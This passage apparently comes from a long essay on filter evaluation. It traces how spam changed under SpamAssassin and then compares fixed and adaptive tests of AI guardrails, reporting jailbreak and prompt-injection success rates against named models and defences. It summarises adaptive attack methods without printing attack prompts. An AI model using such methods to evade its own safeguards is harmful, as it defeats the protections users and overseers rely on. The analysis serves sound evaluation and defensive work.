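The remaining 36% is the most informative group. The first three releases caught at most 7% of it, but release 3.2.0 caught practically all of it. The group still made up almost half of all spam in 2010, though it should have shrunk to very little if spammers generally dropped whatever SpamAssassin had learned to catch.

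### Did the filters cause the decline?

Guerra and colleagues interpret the falling match counts as a sign that spammers notice when filters detect their tactics and then use those tactics less. The falling counts alone do not establish this, because developers write rules from the spam they have just seen. Suppose that in December 2006 they write rules for the ten largest spam campaigns, all the same size. During 2007, six of the campaigns end because the sellers run out of stock or customers, and six new ones replace them. The rules now match 40% as much spam as before, and they match the most spam in the year just before their release, although no spammer has responded to a filter.

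The study's results make it a serious possibility that spammers' tricks would have become rarer even without the filter. Effective rules for new kinds of spam appeared only after those kinds had grown to more than 10% of the total. If developers target tricks when they are unusually common, those tricks will usually become rarer afterwards, whatever the filter does.

The drop between 2006 and 2007 has other possible causes. Guerra and colleagues date release 3.2.0 to January 2007, but Apache SpamAssassin's news page dates it to May 2, so a third of the year had passed before most users could install it. The archive also has fewer messages for 2007 than for 2006 or 2008. During 2006, one of Guenter's traps, a wildcard address, received so much spam that Guenter shut it off. Guenter describes the lost mail as duplicates of spam that also arrived elsewhere. Losing duplicates need not eliminate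 any kind of spam from the archive, but it can change each kind's share of the total, which is what the 65% and 30% figures measure.

The spam of 2006 was also unusual. In Microsoft's *Today is my 8-year anniversary of fighting spam* (2012), an analyst remembers that year's huge outbreak of image spam, which put the sales pitch in a picture and was good at evading filters. Image spam later became much less popular, and most filters had adapted to it. Spammers seem to have abandoned it in response to many companies' filters, not one SpamAssassin release.

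*The Life of a SpamAssassin Rule* (jmason.ie, 2005) provides a better test because it follows a single rule that was published before it was released. The rule looked for an odd format in the markers that separate the parts of a message. It matched 17.5% of a large spam collection and no legitimate mail. A contributor proposed it on May 15, 2004, it entered SpamAssassin's public code the next day, and it reached ordinary users with a release in mid-September. The rule held steady for four months, although it should have weakened from late May if spammers had been reading the code. It declined a little after the September release and was still matching a good portion of spam in May 2005.

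This is decent evidence that spammers reacted slowly to SpamAssassin, but the rule isn't typical, because it was chosen to show that very successful rules can last. The post offers two guesses about why it lasted. Many spammers may have been using pirated bulk-mailing software and unable to get updates. SpamAssassin may also have been a minor target compared with the filters at AOL, then a large email provider.

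SpamAssassin's developers could have separated the explanations by withholding a random half of the new rules from each release and privately recording how much spam those rules would have matched. If the released rules had then weakened faster than the withheld ones, the difference would have measured the spammers' reaction. The archive studies had no such comparison.

Even if matches really declined, more spam did not necessarily get through. A message that used to match six SpamAssassin rules and now matches four may still score above the threshold. Guerra and colleagues got similar results when they repeated their search for the best release using total scores instead of rule counts, but they left out sender lists. They also didn't test the releases on legitimate mail, so a release may have come out best only because it was stricter.

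Bait addresses also miss much of what determined attackers do. A spammer who has worked out how to beat Hotmail's filter sends the resulting spam to Hotmail users and has little reason to send it to a private domain. The archive can therefore show drift and abandonment, but it probably contains few traces of spammers searching for ways past a filter.

### Tricks that died out and tricks that stayed

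Pu and Webb (2006) used SpamAssassin's rules to track individual spam tricks from month to month. They classified a trick's history as extinction if the trick fell to zero or nearly zero during the study, coexistence if it persisted to the end even though filters detected it, and complex if the pattern was mixed or highly variable.

Guerra and colleagues' example of extinction is the use of HTML, the code that formats web pages and many emails, to hide words from filters. This trick became common in 2003 and slowly declined from the end of that year. They found that SpamAssassin's rules against it first appeared in release 3.0.0, and concluded that filters had driven it out. But that release came out in September 2004, so it cannot have started the decline, though other filters may have.

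Figures from Hotmail are stronger evidence. In 2003, 5% of the spam sent to Hotmail disguised letters as numeric codes. This trick was easy to detect, and its share fell to 0% in 2004, after Microsoft and others began detecting it. Over the same period, the share of spam that broke words up with invisible tags rose from 7% to 15%. That trick has many variants, some of them hard to detect. Spammers abandoning the first trick because filters caught it would explain the difference, whereas a general loss of interest in HTML would not, because both tricks used HTML to hide words from the same filter.

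The use of forbidden characters in subject lines is an example of coexistence. SpamAssassin began to detect them in 2003, yet the share of spam containing them rose from about 1% before the rule to 5% after it, and fell only after 2008. Some of these senders may not have been trying to evade filters, since software that handles non-English text badly can produce the same characters.

Spammers may have kept using other tricks that filters detected because those tricks came with a larger benefit. Guerra and colleagues list ten prominent cases of coexistence, and five of them involve rules that check how the sending computer identifies itself to the mail server. Several of those rules look for names typical of home internet connections. Microsoft's analyst recalls that spammers turned to botnets, networks of infected computers, from 2006. A botnet gave a spammer thousands of machines to send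 from, which probably helped much more than avoiding a few points on a SpamAssassin score would have.

Irwin and Friedman, in *Spam Construction Trends*, repeated the study on 169,274 messages received between 2003 and 2007. The counts below are numbers of SpamAssassin tests, each of which detects one trick:

| Pattern | Pu and Webb | Irwin and Friedman |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 236 (48%) | 316 (51%) |
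| Coexistence | 64 (13%) | 197 (31%) |
| Complex | 195 (39%) | 111 (18%) |

Both studies put about half of the tricks in the extinct group, but the agreement is weaker than it looks. Pu and Webb had not published their sorting method, so Irwin and Friedman devised their own. For each trick they added up the changes in its share of spam from one month to the next:

c = Σ | f(n) − f(n + 1) |

Here f(n) is the share of month n's spam that used the trick. A trick with a large total counted as having a complex history. They classified the remaining tricks by a score that gave later months more weight, and a trick that did not appear in the final month could not count as coexisting. Under this method, a trick that never appeared counts as extinct.

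Rare tricks could also end up there by chance. The collection averaged 3,385 messages a month, so a trick used in one of every 3,385 messages had a 37% chance of not appearing in a final month of average size. The 51% is therefore probably too high.

### Why spam seemed both stable and volatile

Some researchers doubted that spam changed quickly. Sullivan (2003), in *Update from the Analysis & Characterization Group*, reported on about 2,500 spam messages accumulated over two and a half years. He wrote that spam did change, "but *very* slowly", with long stable periods and occasional jumps.

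According to Guerra and colleagues, he ran SpamAssassin's rules on the messages and then used principal component analysis, which replaces many related measurements with a few combined ones that preserve as much of the variation as possible. Two combined measurements preserved 86% of the variation. The one that preserved 70% did not change over time, but the one that preserved 16% did.

On the SpamBayes filter project's mailing list, Montanaro (2004) objected that accounting for 86% of the variation is not the same as catching 86% of the spam. Even if it were, users needed a filter that caught more than 99%, and the analysis did not address false alarms.

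The choice of rules may also have made spam look more stable than it was. The messages came from a collection that Juntunen (2004) had kept since late 2000 and recently run through SpamAssassin 2.6.1. By then the developers had probably deleted many of the rules for tricks that spammers no longer used. A study that relies on the surviving rules cannot show those tricks disappearing or detect new ones that have no rule yet.

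Measurements of Hotmail spam over a shorter period showed faster change. Notes on the Apache Software Foundation's wiki summarise a 2004 talk by Geoff Hulten of Microsoft, who compared two samples of Hotmail users' spam taken about a year apart. The average message used 1.33 tricks in 2003 and 1.73 in 2004. One new trick, adding links to reputable websites, appeared in none of the 2003 sample and 10% of the 2004 sample.

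Wang, Irani and Pu, in *A Study on Evolution of Email Spam Over Fifteen Years*, later analysed 5.1 million messages from Guenter's archive, up to 2013, and found that some features of spam changed faster than others. Business offers were the most common topic until 2004, after which the top topic changed more often. The share of spam containing HTML pages peaked in 2003, 2007 and 2009. Spammers commonly copied messages openly to many recipients until 2004 but rarely did so by 2011, perhaps because filters had started to treat long recipient lists as a warning sign.

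The routes that messages took changed most slowly. The average number of relays between sender and recipient rose from two in 1998 to almost eight in 2013. Wang and colleagues concede that spammers may have forged some of these routes, but expect few forgeries because they are costly.

These findings conflict less than they seem to, partly because they describe different features of the mail. The words in a message change with the product being sold, sometimes within a week, while its format depends on the sender's software and can stay the same for years. A reply on the SpamBayes list attributed the usual tricks to the bulk-mailing programs and the spammers who used them. If so, a trick lasts as long as its users keep the same program.

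Spammers also had more reason to adapt to some filters than to others. At Hotmail, they adapted within a week of deployment to some techniques that had worked well on a broad range of past mail. A spammer who beat Hotmail's filter could reach hundreds of millions of people, and could use a free account to check whether the spam got through. Beating a new SpamAssassin rule gave access only to scattered servers, many of which ran other versions or settings.

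The most important difference may be between all spam and the spam that gets through. Sullivan's group also compared the spam that different people received and found it nearly the same, because untargeted bulk mail far outnumbered everything else. Suppose that 9,000 out of 10,000 spam messages come from senders who never change their methods, and a filter misses 0.5% of these, or 45. The other 1,000 come from senders who keep adapting, and the filter misses 30% of these, or 300. The adaptive senders produce 10% of the spam but 87% of the misses. If they change methods every month, spam as a whole will look stable in a study, even though most of the spam that reaches users is new each month.

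## Fixed test sets and adaptive tests

When most spam comes from senders who never change their methods, a test on collected spam mainly measures how well a filter handles those senders. Tests of AI guardrails have a similar problem if they rely on a list of well-known attacks. Such a list is a static benchmark, a set of test items that testers reuse unchanged on different filters and at different times. In an adaptive test, a person or program attacks a particular filter and changes the attack when it fails.

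### What a fixed set does well

A fixed test set makes comparisons repeatable because every filter faces the same attacks. Comparisons are less repeatable with adaptive tests. *Jailbreak Distillation* (Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues, 2025) points out that automated attackers write different prompts for each model and spend uneven amounts of computation on them. Small changes in an attack's settings can also change its success rate a lot. A fixed set also takes less work to use, since the tester only has to run stored prompts.

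Fixed sets are also good for regression testing, which means rerunning old tests after every change to check that what used to work still does. Suppose a filter blocked 480 of 500 old attacks before its operator retrained it and blocks 430 afterwards. The operator can tell that the retraining broke something, even if nobody uses those 500 attacks any more.

MLCommons, an industry consortium, designed its jailbreak benchmark partly for this purpose. Goel, Parrish and colleagues (2025), in *AILuminate Security*, describe the draft version, 0.5, and recommend rerunning it whenever the model changes or a new class of attack appears. The benchmark puts each harmful request to a model plainly, then again after rewording it with known jailbreaks, and reports the difference:

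resilience gap = safe-answer rate for plain requests − safe-answer rate under attack

A model that answers 95% of plain requests safely and 80% of the reworded ones has a gap of 15 percentage points.

Matched items can also isolate one cause. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025) tested guardrails on the same requests with and without retrieved documents, the kind of text a chatbot adds when it searches files before answering. Adding the documents changed the verdicts of guardrails that screen requests in 3% to 24% of cases, depending on the guardrail, and most changes were from right to wrong. Because the requests were identical, harder requests cannot explain the errors.

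These advantages disappear if testers change several things at once. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026), which came out a year after the draft version, used 264 harmful requests to test eight open-weight models, which anyone can download. Jailbreaks raised the share of unsafe answers from 11.08% to 18.65%, a gap of 7.57 percentage points, compared with 19.8 points in the draft. Maple and colleagues warn against concluding from the smaller gap that models had become more robust, because the models, requests, attacks and judge had all changed. The three smaller models in the new test had an average gap of about 21 points, close to the draft's result.

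Three of the five larger models gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than to plain requests. They may have recognised the jailbreaks or failed to understand the reworded requests. Errors by the judge could also explain the result. Compared with human labels, it flagged 37.9% of safe answers as unsafe and missed 16.4% of unsafe ones. Those rates cannot hold across the whole benchmark, because a judge that flags 37.9% of safe answers would have flagged far more than 18.65% of all answers. Its error rates on the benchmark are unknown, and they could matter for a gap as small as 7.57 points.

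### Four ways a score loses its meaning

Even if testers keep everything fixed, a benchmark score can become less informative for four reasons:

- **Leaks into training.** People copy published attacks into datasets, and developers train filters on those datasets, perhaps without knowing that they contain test items.
- **Patches.** Developers deliberately block the published prompts. This is a real improvement if attackers still use them, but the score may rise much more than the protection does.
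- **New attacks.** Attackers stop using the methods in the test set.
- **A new model behind the filter.** A request that slips past the filter does little harm if the model cannot answer it well. A more capable or more compliant model may turn the same miss into a serious failure.

Leaks and patches raise the score without improving protection by as much. New attacks and new models can weaken protection without changing the filter's score at all. Different comparisons would reveal each cause:

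| Cause | Comparison that would reveal it |
|---|---|
| Leak into training | Published items and unpublished items from the same source, for filters trained before and after publication |
| Patch | Published prompts and reworded versions of them, before and after each update |
| New attacks | One unchanged filter on attacks from successive months |
| New model | The same filter and prompts, with the old model and the new one |

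Suppose testers write 400 attacks and publish a random half. A filter trained before publication misses 10% of each half. Its successor misses 2% of the published attacks and 8% of the unpublished ones. The score on the published half has improved by eight points, but only two of those points reflect better protection against attacks of this kind the developer had not seen.

This comparison cannot distinguish a leak from a deliberate patch, because both make a filter better at the published items than at the unpublished ones. Telling them apart requires the developer's records of what went into training and what each update changed.

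### Public prompts and new prompts

Comparing old prompts with newly written ones is harder than it looks. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten publicly available guardrails on 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 new ones. These are the results for five of them, as percentages of prompts that the guardrail classified correctly:

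| Guardrail | Public prompts | New prompts | All harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0 | 33.8 | 91.2 |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1 | 41.5 | 91.8 |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8 | 46.9 | 88.0 |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2 | 49.7 | 65.7 |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1 | 24.8 | 97.3 |

Some of these drops are misleading because the two sets contain different mixtures of harmful and harmless prompts. About 500 of the public prompts were harmless, but only 10 of the new ones were. A guardrail that rarely blocks anything therefore does much better on the public set.

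We can roughly estimate from Young's totals how often the guardrails caught harmful prompts. LlamaGuard-3-8B caught about 22% of the harmful public prompts and between 19% and 27% of the harmful new ones, so its apparent drop of 26 points comes almost entirely from the different mix of harmful and harmless prompts in the two sets. Qwen3Guard-8B caught about 90% of the harmful public prompts but only 29% to 36% of the harmful new ones, so most of its drop comes from missing more harmful prompts.

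The reason for that drop is less clear. Young suspects that public prompts had leaked into training but says the data cannot prove it. Another possible reason is that many public prompts openly ask for something harmful, whereas the new ones are framed as business or research requests. One of Young's examples, which many people would call harmless, asks which security mechanisms protect against social engineering. A fairer test for leaks would use new prompts that resemble the public ones as closely as possible.

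Young recommends judging guardrails by how little accuracy they lose on new prompts. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B did best by that standard, losing 6.5 points, but it also got about a third of the harmless prompts wrong. A guardrail that blocked everything would score 62% on the public prompts and 93% on the new ones, so it would appear to generalise better than any of the ten guardrails tested.

A filter can also fail on unfamiliar prompts when nothing has leaked and no attacker has adapted. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, trained probes on 18 datasets containing about 105,000 prompts. When the test prompts came from the same datasets as the training prompts, the area under the ROC curve was 0.996. Fomin then left out one dataset at a time, trained on the others and tested on the one left out. The area fell to 0.912, which means that the probes scored the harmless prompt above the harmful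 one in 8.8% of pairs, up from 0.4%.

The probes had partly learned to recognise datasets instead of attacks. Several datasets contained only malicious prompts and several others only harmless ones, so anything that identified one of these datasets also revealed whether the prompt was malicious. A separate classifier could identify a prompt's dataset 96.6% of the time. Testing on whole datasets left out of training is an easy way to detect this problem before attackers are involved. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) describes an evaluation that also removes duplicates across datasets and sets a single threshold with a low false alarm rate.

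Researchers need dated prompts to measure the effect of newer attacks. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) assembled 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 ordinary queries from February to December 2023. They trained a filter on the first month's data and left it unchanged, and its miss rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over nine months. A second version, retrained every week on its own classifications, kept up with most of the change in jailbreaks.

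This is better evidence of ageing than Young's comparison, because the filter stayed the same and the attacks came in chronological order. But the filter never protected a real service, so nobody was trying to get past it. Jailbreak writers were probably reacting to the safeguards of ChatGPT and similar products. A filter that attackers were studying might have aged much faster. The dates are also partly simulated. For one source, the researchers sampled jailbreaks for each day according to how many votes each had on a jailbreak-sharing website.

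### Attacks aimed at one defence

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) studied twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, chose the type of attack that seemed most likely to work on each, and adjusted it to that defence. The automated attacks proposed prompts, scored the results and used the best ones to propose more. Attack success rates had first been reported as near zero for most of the defences, but in these tests they exceeded 90% for most.

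Spotlighting marks the trusted parts of a prompt so that the model pays more attention to them. Fixed attacks from a public test set succeeded against it as little as 1% of the time, while adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time. For MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt injection, the attack success rate was 2% with fixed attacks and 96% with adaptive ones.

Four of the twelve defences were filters. Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against three of them (Protect AI's detector, Meta's PromptGuard and Google's Model Armor) and 71% of the time against the fourth, PIGuard. The attack program received each filter's confidence score after every attempt. Someone attacking a commercial service might learn only whether a request was blocked, so attacks there may succeed less often.

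Attackers did not always need inside knowledge, though. A defence called MELON relies on a secret prompt. An automated attack designed without any knowledge of MELON succeeded 76% of the time, and one designed with full knowledge of it succeeded 95% of the time, so persistence accounted for most of the success.

Nasr and colleagues also ran a contest in which more than 500 people attacked the defences. In the cases they used to compare people with the automated search, the search succeeded in 69% and the people in 100%. A case counted as a human success if any one participant got through, so the 100% figure is weak evidence of a typical attacker's chances.

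The study covers defences from 2025 and earlier. A more recent comparison comes from Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, which tested Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 and later added Fable 5.1. The test used 7,826 harmful requests and several kinds of attack. These are the attack success rates for three of them:

| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
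|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed ways of disguising a request | 0.17% | 0.04% | Not tested |
| One persuasive rewording, without feedback | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Search that responds to the model's answers | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |

Against Opus 4.8, the search succeeded on at least eight times as many requests, proportionally, as the fixed disguises. The two success rates differ by a factor of fifty, but they count attempts differently. Franco counted each of the six disguises applied to a request as a separate attempt, while a whole search counted as one. The fixed disguises succeeded 80 times, so even if each success was on a different request, they worked on only 1.0% of requests.

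Franco did not reproduce the filters and monitoring used with these models in normal service, so the figures mainly reflect the models' own training to refuse. The figures also depend heavily on the judges. The June 2026 abstract of *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* reported success rates of up to 11.5% for Opus 4.8 and 6.1% for Fable 5, based on a majority vote of three judges. One judge had agreed with nearly every success that the attack program reported. Franco later replaced the panel with five judges and required four to agree, and the highest rates fell to 8.5% and 5.0%.

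Results from adaptive tests are hard to compare when the attacker changes, as the results for Fable 5.1 show. On the two kinds of attack tested on all three models, the combined success rate rose from 2.72% for Fable 5 to 8.19% for Fable 5.1. But Franco had also switched to a newer attacker model by then, so part of the rise may be due to a better attacker. Franco argues that a better attacker cannot explain the whole rise, because the search became less successful on child-safety requests. Rerunning the Fable 5 test with the new attacker would show how much of the rise came from the switch, but Franco has not done this.

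### How much a good fixed score shows

Nasr and colleagues' case against relying on fixed tests can be set out as follows:

- What matters is how a defence holds up against the strongest attacker.
- A fixed test set does not contain that attacker.
- So a good score on a fixed set shows little about the defence.

The focus on the strongest attacker comes from computer security, where designers assume that attackers know the system and have plenty of computing power. Nasr and colleagues chose not to assess how hard each defence was to break. This approach makes sense for a guardrail against biological weapons, where one success could be catastrophic and whoever finds a jailbreak can share it, but less sense for a spam filter.

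Real attackers have limited budgets, so a filter that stops everyone who would give up within an hour is useful even if a well-equipped laboratory can break it in a week. Nasr and colleagues counter that a defence does not offer true cryptographic security if a cluster of ordinary processors can overcome it in a day. That is true, but a guardrail can prevent a lot of harm without meeting the standards of cryptography. It would be more reasonable to test against the strongest attacker likely to try, with the budget that attacker is likely to have.

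Even this weaker premise does not justify relying on the fixed score, because some attacks outside the usual test sets take little effort. In Franco's study, just over half of the successful searches against Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 worked at the first of three steps. Against Fable 5.1, a single rewording without feedback did almost as well as the full search. A language model wrote all of these attacks without help from a human expert. If attackers with small budgets can do this, a near-zero score on old disguises is little evidence that the safeguard stops them either.

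A fixed test set almost by definition excludes the strongest attacker, since a stored prompt cannot change after a filter blocks it. But stored prompts can still come from strong attackers. The rewordings that worked on Fable 5.1 used no feedback from the model, so a fixed set containing them would have revealed the weakness. Some static benchmarks therefore fail because their prompts are old, not because they are fixed.

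Adaptive tests don't contain the strongest attacker either. The automated search missed almost a third of the cases in which people succeeded, and a larger or more motivated group might have done better against the strongest defences. Nasr and colleagues accept that failing to break a defence never proves it robust. A low attack success rate in an adaptive test is more convincing than one on a fixed set, but how convincing depends on how hard the attackers tried.

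A filter that scores badly on a fixed set of well-known attacks will also miss anyone who copies them, and a good score is evidence that it stops those people. Nasr and colleagues grant that filters can block unsophisticated attackers, but none of these studies measured how common such attackers are. If 95 out of 100 attackers only copied public prompts, a filter that stopped all 95 would leave five. That would be a great success against ordinary fraud, but with biological weapons the remaining five might be the only ones capable of serious harm.

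### Hidden and renewed test sets

Keeping test items secret is one remedy for leaks and patches. In *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes*, McGregor, Lu and colleagues (2025) rated 26 AI benchmarks from 0 to 100 on longevity, meaning how well their designers had guarded against loss of value over time. The two highest-scoring benchmarks both have hidden test items. MLCommons' general safety benchmark, AILuminate, scored 75, and the private version of the reasoning test ARC-AGI scored 52. No other benchmark scored above 28.

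These ratings reflect the precautions each benchmark's makers took, not how quickly its scores lost meaning. McGregor and colleagues compared the ratings with how quickly models improved on seven benchmarks, but considered the sample far too small to support conclusions. Some of these researchers had also worked on AILuminate.

Secrecy makes results harder to check. MLCommons does not publish which attacks it uses or which models make up its judge, though it keeps the full records for authorised reviewers. Secrecy can also weaken over time, because a developer who is allowed to run a hidden test without limit can learn from the scores which changes help. Anyone who tests a company's model over the internet also has to send the company the prompts, which is partly why Maple and colleagues left out closed models. Leaving them out is a serious limitation for testing guardrails, since the most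 heavily guarded models are closed. Hidden sets also don't include attacks developed after the sets were written.

Regularly renewed test sets deal with that problem better. Zhang and colleagues started with 200 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public benchmark, and ran existing attack methods on four small open models. They kept the prompts that worked on the most models, then tested them on ten other models not used in the selection. These prompts succeeded 81.8% of the time on average, compared with 18.4% for HarmBench's own prompts. A random selection from the same pool of attacks succeeded 53.1% of the time, so both the newer attacks and the selection contributed. Testers can rerun the process when new models and attacks appear.

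A harder test is not always more informative. Zhang and colleagues counted how many pairs of models each benchmark could distinguish with confidence. HarmBench distinguished 75.6% of pairs and the hardest new set only 71.1%, perhaps because its prompts succeeded against so many models that the models looked alike. The researchers built a slightly easier set by choosing the best prompts for each request in turn. Its prompts succeeded 73.3% of the time, and it distinguished 84.4% of pairs.

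Selecting attacks by their success can also make a comparison unfair. For the MLCommons benchmark, Maple and colleagues tuned the attacks on three models, one of which was later tested. They note that this may have inflated that model's measured gap.

Renewing the test set also makes results harder to compare over time. If a filter missed 5% of last year's set and misses 12% of this year's, the filter may have become worse or the new set may be harder. Testers can distinguish the two by running both sets on the same version of the filter when they switch. If that version misses 5% of the old set and 12% of the new one, the whole difference comes from the change of set.

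### Filter versions against attack dates

Testers can extend this idea by keeping every version of the filter and every batch of attacks, and testing each version on each batch. In the previous section, the study that ran six SpamAssassin releases on twelve years of spam did roughly this. The table below uses invented numbers for a guardrail that its operator updates every three months. Each figure is a miss rate, with the threshold set for a false alarm rate of 0.1%:

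| Filter version | January attacks | April attacks | July attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 4% | 11% | 19% |
| April | 2% | 5% | 13% |
| July | 1% | 3% | 6% |

Protection became slightly worse over the three versions, even though each version was better than the one before. When they went into service, they missed 4%, 5% and 6% of the attacks current at the time. An operator who tested each new version only on the January attacks would see the miss rate fall from 4% to 2% to 1% and conclude that the guardrail was improving.

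The table also suggests how much worse the filter gets between updates. The April version misses 5% of attacks when it is new but 13% of the July attacks, which it faces just before the July version replaces it. An operator who measures only on release days would report 5% for the April version and 6% for the July version, and overlook the 13%. In this example, updating more often might help more than improving each update.

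Leaks can affect only some of the figures. The January filter cannot have learned from the July attacks, because they did not exist when its developers trained it. But the July filter may well have learned from the January attacks, so its 1% figure may be too low. To check for this, testers could give developers half of each batch and keep the other half secret.

If the July batch contained only attacks that had already got past the April filter, that filter would miss 100% of them because of how they were selected. Each quarter's batch should therefore include both failed and successful attempts, from attackers with similar skill and time. Testers also need to use the same judge throughout, and either keep the same model behind the filter or repeat the table for each new model.

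Even a carefully built table cannot show what the January filter's miss rate would have been if it had stayed in service, and better record-keeping would not help. Its 19% miss rate is on the July attacks, which attackers wrote in response to the later filters then in service. If the operator had kept the January filter, attackers might have gone on using the January attacks, which still worked 4% of the time, or they might have found something much more effective against it.

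## Online evaluation

Online evaluation tests a filter on items in order of arrival and gives it feedback after each one, as in normal use. It suits the many spam filters that learn from every message, because they have no fixed versions to compare in a table against attack dates, as filters updated every few months do. The best-documented example is the TREC Spam Track, which ran from 2005 to 2007.

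### The TREC protocol

Each filter in the track had to respond to a few standard commands from a test program. Cormack and Lynam's *TREC 2007 Spam (and Email) Track Guidelines* (2007) cover all three years. The basic test worked like this:

1. The program installs the filter and prepares it for one stream of mail.
2. It passes the filter the next message in chronological order.
3. The filter returns a verdict, spam or legitimate, and a score that is higher the more the message looks like spam.
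4. The program records both, then gives the filter the true label, from which the filter can learn.
5. The program repeats steps 2 to 4 until the mail runs out, then removes the filter.

In online evaluation, the filter classifies each message before receiving its label, so every message first tests the filter and then trains it. Suppose a new spam campaign sends 100 messages, and a filter misses the first three before it has learned enough to catch the other 97. Online evaluation gives a miss rate of 3%, which is what the user experienced. Testing the filter from before the campaign on the same messages would give 100%, and testing the filter from after it would give 0%.

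Other rules kept developers from inflating their results. In 2007 they had to submit their filters by July 12, the day before the organisers released the public test mail, so no filter could have trained on it. The filters also had no network access, so they could not look up a sender's reputation.

The organisers wanted to use real mail, but few people will publish their mail. So they had developers submit their filters, and the owners of private mail ran them. An AI company could let outsiders test guardrails on real conversations in the same way, without sharing the conversations.

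In 2005 the track tested 53 filters from 17 organisations on 318,482 messages, according to Virus Bulletin. About 226,000 of these were the private mail of three people. The public collection combined mail from the energy company Enron with newer spam, which the organisers altered to look as if it had been sent to Enron's staff. With thresholds set to block 0.1% of the legitimate public mail, the best filter missed 1.78% of the spam, and the weakest organisation's best filter missed 99.5%.

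### Eight months of one person's mail

The protocol grew out of Cormack and Lynam's earlier study, which used the 49,086 messages that one man received from August 2003 to March 2004. They concluded that content-based filters could remove about 98% of spam while losing 0.1% of legitimate mail.

They also ran SpamAssassin in several set-ups on this mail. The last column shows the miss rate at the start and end of the eight months, according to a curve they fitted to the results:

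| SpamAssassin set-up | Legitimate mail blocked | Spam missed | Spam missed, start to end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules, plus learning from true labels | 0.07% | 1.51% | 1.68% to 1.36% |
| Learning from true labels, no rules | 0.17% | 2.10% | 2.51% to 1.74% |
| Rules, no learning | 0.19% | 9.49% | 7.73% to 11.37% |
| Rules, plus learning from its own verdicts | 0.11% | 8.11% | 18.03% to 2.67% |

The set-up without learning used the same rules throughout, so its rising miss rate shows that the spam became harder for those rules to catch. The rise doesn't show whether spammers were reacting to filters or just selling different things. With learning from true labels, the miss rate fell slightly, from 1.68% to 1.36%, though this could be chance.

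On average, the set-up that learned from its own verdicts did barely better than the rules alone, but by the end it was missing about a quarter as much spam. The fitted curve is a simplification, because bursts of viruses and bounced messages caused temporary jumps in the miss rate. Even so, the average would have badly misled someone choosing a filter for the following year.

The study's best filter set-up blocked six legitimate messages in eight months. Three were receipts or similar notices and none was personal, although personal messages made up about half of the man's legitimate mail.

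### Late labels and missing labels

Real users don't correct every mistake immediately. The later TREC tests therefore varied the feedback, and NIST's *Proceedings* (2007) list four kinds:

- **Immediate:** the filter gets the true label after every message.
- **Delayed:** labels come later, or possibly never.
- **Partial:** the filter gets labels only for mail to some of the recipients.
- **Active:** the filter may request a limited number of labels.

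In the 2006 track, delayed labels came in batches that averaged 500 to 1,000 messages. Cormack reports the area above the ROC curve, where lower is better. On the four mail collections combined, every filter did worse with the delay. The filter that did best without the delay rose from 0.0295% to 0.1914%. A Tufts University filter rose only from 0.0370% to 0.1079%, which made it the best with the delay. A Humboldt University filter, which had trained on a lot of mail beforehand, got only slightly worse, going from 0.1731% to 0.2013%.

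In 2007 the organisers made the delayed test harsher by labelling only the first 10,000 of 75,419 messages. Sculley and Wachman, in *Relaxed Online SVMs in the TREC Spam Filtering Track*, report how one of their filters did with different sets of labels:

| Messages labelled | Number of labels | Area above the ROC curve |
|---|---|---|
| All | 75,419 | 0.0103% |
| Chosen by the filter | At most 1,000 | 0.0144% |
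| The first 10,000 | 10,000 | 0.0225% |
| All mail to some recipients | 30,388 | 0.0858% |
| The first 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.1105% |
| A random 1,000 | 1,000 | 2.9541% |

The filter did almost as well with 1,000 labels as with all 75,419 when it requested labels for messages that scored close to the threshold. Labeling randomly chosen messages worked badly, probably because only one message in 75 was labeled, so the filter classified thousands of messages with hardly any training.

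The partial-feedback result is the most important for guardrails. The filter did much worse with 30,388 labels from some recipients than with 10,000 from everyone. The area above the curve was 0.019% on mail to the people who supplied labels and 1.75% on everyone else's. A year earlier, Cormack had decided not to test missing labels separately because he expected them to have the same effect as a smaller training set. That is true only if the missing labels are like the ones the filter receives. A guardrail trained on jailbreaks reported by bounty hunters may likewise learn little about the jailbreaks of people who don't report theirs.

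### A replay cannot provoke a reaction

The TREC tests replayed recorded traffic. A filter could learn from message 5,000 before it classified message 5,001, but the senders could not adapt to the filter because their messages were fixed in advance.

In a hypothetical example, a spammer tries several versions of an advertisement on an email provider, finds that the fourth gets through, and sends a million copies of it. A researcher records some of this mail and replays it to a new filter, which blocks the fourth version and gets credit for every recorded copy. If the provider had been using the new filter, the spammer would have dropped the fourth version after one test message and tried a fifth. The replay contains no fifth version, so the researcher can't tell whether the filter would have caught it.

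The size of this error depends on how closely senders watch the filter. No spammer was going to study one man's copy of SpamAssassin, so Cormack and Lynam's replay is probably close to what he would have experienced with each filter. A replay would be much less accurate for Hotmail, where spammers opened accounts to test their messages, or for a guardrail on a leading AI model.

*The TREC 2006 Spam Filter Evaluation Track* (Cormack, 2007) concluded that spammers had not defeated content-based filters, since new mail was no harder to classify than old mail. This is good evidence about typical spam. But spammers had never had a chance to adapt to most of the filters entered in 2006, so the test is little evidence of how those filters would have held up at a large provider.

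Conversations with an AI model are harder to replay than email because a user's next request often depends on the model's last answer, whereas an email arrives whether or not the filter blocked the previous one. If the guardrail under test would have blocked the second answer in a conversation, the user might never have made the recorded third request. A replay is therefore reliable only up to the point where the tested guardrail's decision first differs from the original one.

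### Live tests of spam filters

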